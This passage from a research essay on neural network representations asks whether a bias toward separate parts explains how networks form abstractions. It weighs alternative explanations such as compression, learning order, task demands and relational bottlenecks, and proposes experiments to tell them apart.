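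A second difficulty is that the network could tolerate the error instead of adding a variable. In Shai and colleagues' noisy data, the hidden cause changes at every token. At 20% noise, ignoring the correlations it creates adds only about 0.00015 bits to our estimate of the penalty on the second token, which would hardly push a network to add a variable.

A lasting cause puts much more pressure on a network to represent it. Suppose a die is equally likely to be fair or loaded, so that it lands on six with probability 1/6 or 1/2. A predictor that treats every roll as unrelated to the others always gives a six a probability of 1/3. If we count only whether each roll is a six, this predictor loses an average of about 0.09 bits on every roll compared with one that has identified the die. That is hundreds of times the penalty in the noisy data. We should therefore expect networks to represent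 causes that persist, such as the language of a document or its author's attitude, before they represent causes that change with every token.

But this reply weakens the role of the bias toward parts. The die's bias is worth representing because doing so improves prediction, and this is equally true for a network with no preference for parts. The bias toward parts would explain something more only if it made the network represent shared causes sooner, more separately, or when doing so improves prediction less.

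Networks may also get the benefit of a shared cause without representing it as such. Ray and colleagues discuss a coin whose bias could take any value. The observer's belief about future tosses then depends on two numbers, the fraction of heads and the number of tosses. Ray and colleagues leave open whether a model stores this belief or works it out from running tallies. Either way, the observer can forget the order of the tosses. Twenty tosses have 1,048,576 possible sequences but only 21 possible counts of heads. This coarse-graining comes entirely from discarding what doesn't matter for prediction, since a single coin has no parts to separate.

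### Is the early factored form a simplified description?

The lossy factored form is coarser than the joint form because many joint beliefs give the same separate beliefs. If each of two machines is on with probability 1/2, the probability that both are on could be anything from 0 to 1/2.

But this simplification removes the wrong information for forming general concepts. It keeps every detail about each machine and drops the correlation between them, which reflects what they have in common. A factory manager who wanted a simple description would report that the day was busy and leave out the individual machines.

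Perhaps abstraction comes at the next stage. Once a network has learned about each machine separately, it still has to learn the correlations between machines, and one shared variable can account for many of them. On this view, the directions the network adds after its factored stage should encode shared causes. Researchers could check this in the networks trained on noisy tokens by testing whether the added directions track the probability that the latest token was noise. Shai and colleagues counted those directions but didn't identify what they represent.

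Coarse-graining can also make factoring harder. When Ehrlich and colleagues hid one agent's output, the beliefs about the two agents became dependent on each other. A network that merges details could make its beliefs dependent in the same way, and a bias toward parts would then discourage that kind of abstraction.

How serious this is depends on which details disappear and when. The hidden outputs in that experiment determined how the other agent's state moved, so an observer without them lost track of both agents. In Simon's building, by contrast, an observer can drop the readings of single cubicles once the temperature within each room has evened out. A network also receives the details before it discards them, so it could use an agent's output to update its beliefs about both agents and then discard the output. Those beliefs would stay separate. Ehrlich and colleagues' networks couldn't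 do this because the hidden outputs weren't in their input.

### Explanations that don't need a bias toward parts

Some of the other explanations concern how much a network can store or how fast it learns. The factory distinguishes between these explanations well, because the machines and the kind of day compete to be represented in the network. In the observed states of the twenty machines, the direction in which all of them rise and fall together accounts for about 66% of the variance, about 37 times as much as any other direction.

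If compression alone explains abstraction, a network with room for only one or two directions should use one for the kind of day and lose most of the detail about individual machines. It would learn the general concept without first learning the parts. If the network is instead biased toward parts, it should use its few directions for particular machines, even though this captures less of the variance.

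The order in which networks learn patterns could have the same effect without any shortage of space. In Saxe and colleagues' theory, a network learns the strongest pattern first, so it should learn the kind of day before the machines whenever the kind of day improves its predictions more. If the experimenter weakens the day's influence and makes each machine's own history more informative, the order should reverse. The argument from parts predicts that the network learns the machines first in both cases, because it adds the shared cause only to explain the correlations that remain.

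The orders of learning observed so far don't settle whether a bias toward parts explains abstraction. Saxe and colleagues' networks learned broad categories first, while Favero and colleagues' diffusion models learned small pieces first, and the second result fits the argument from parts better. Both results are compatible with networks learning strong patterns first. That tendency could also produce the early factored stage, in which case the bias toward parts and the abstraction would share a cause and neither would explain the other.

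The demands of the task might also explain abstraction. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* gives theoretical guarantees that an agent which optimally solves many classification tasks, using evidence that accumulates over time, will isolate the hidden variables along nearly perpendicular directions. On this account, both the separate parts and their invariance come from the tasks the network is trained on. An experimenter could test this against a bias toward parts by training networks on the same factory data to report only whether the day is busy. If task demands explain abstraction, the separate beliefs about the machines should disappear, except for whatever the network needs to judge the day. A strong bias toward parts should preserve them. When Johnston and Fusi trained a network on a single question, its activity represented little besides the answer, which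 favours task demands.

The two explanations are harder to separate for a language model, because predicting the next token amounts to answering many questions at once, and we can't easily remove most of them without changing the data.

Architecture can also produce abstraction directly. In a design called a "relational bottleneck", the later stages of a network receive the relations between inputs but not the attributes of each input. Suppose a network sees three pictures and passes on only how similar each pair is. Its later stages then receive the same pattern of similarities for a red square, a blue circle and another red square as for a cat, a dog and another cat, because in both cases the first and last pictures match and the middle one differs. The network can learn the rule "the first and third are the same" from a few examples and apply it to pictures of new things, provided that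 its encoder can detect which of them match.

Separate parts wouldn't give a network this ability. It might represent colour and shape in perpendicular directions and still learn the rule as a list of colours and shapes, which fails for any colour or shape not on the list. So the two explanations differ most clearly for objects with unfamiliar attributes. The bottleneck can't be the whole explanation for ordinary transformers, because they compare tokens through attention but also pass on the tokens' attributes. But it does show that a network can form some abstractions without a bias toward parts. Simplex has also suggested that architecture matters more outside the training data, where a network's behaviour depends less on what the data contain.

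| Explanation | Prediction that separates it from the others |
|---|---|
| Bias toward parts | The network represents the machines first and the kind of day later, even when the day is the stronger pattern |
| Compression alone | A network short of space keeps the kind of day and loses most of the detail about the machines |
| Strong patterns first | Changing which pattern helps prediction more changes which one the network learns first |
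| Task demands | A network asked only about the kind of day doesn't keep separate beliefs about the machines |
| Restriction to relations | Rules carry over to objects with unfamiliar attributes, which separate parts alone wouldn't achieve |

Confirming these predictions would not show that separate parts cause abstraction, since a network could have a bias toward parts and form its abstractions for some other reason. To test for causation, an experimenter could train one group of networks normally on the factory data and penalize another whenever its directions for different machines became perpendicular. The penalized networks would still need to be able to predict accurately, and a third group with an unrelated penalty of similar strength would show how much any such penalty slows learning. If the networks with overlapping directions represented the kind of day just as early, and a decoder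 for it worked just as well on new combinations of machines, the bias toward parts would contribute little to that abstraction.
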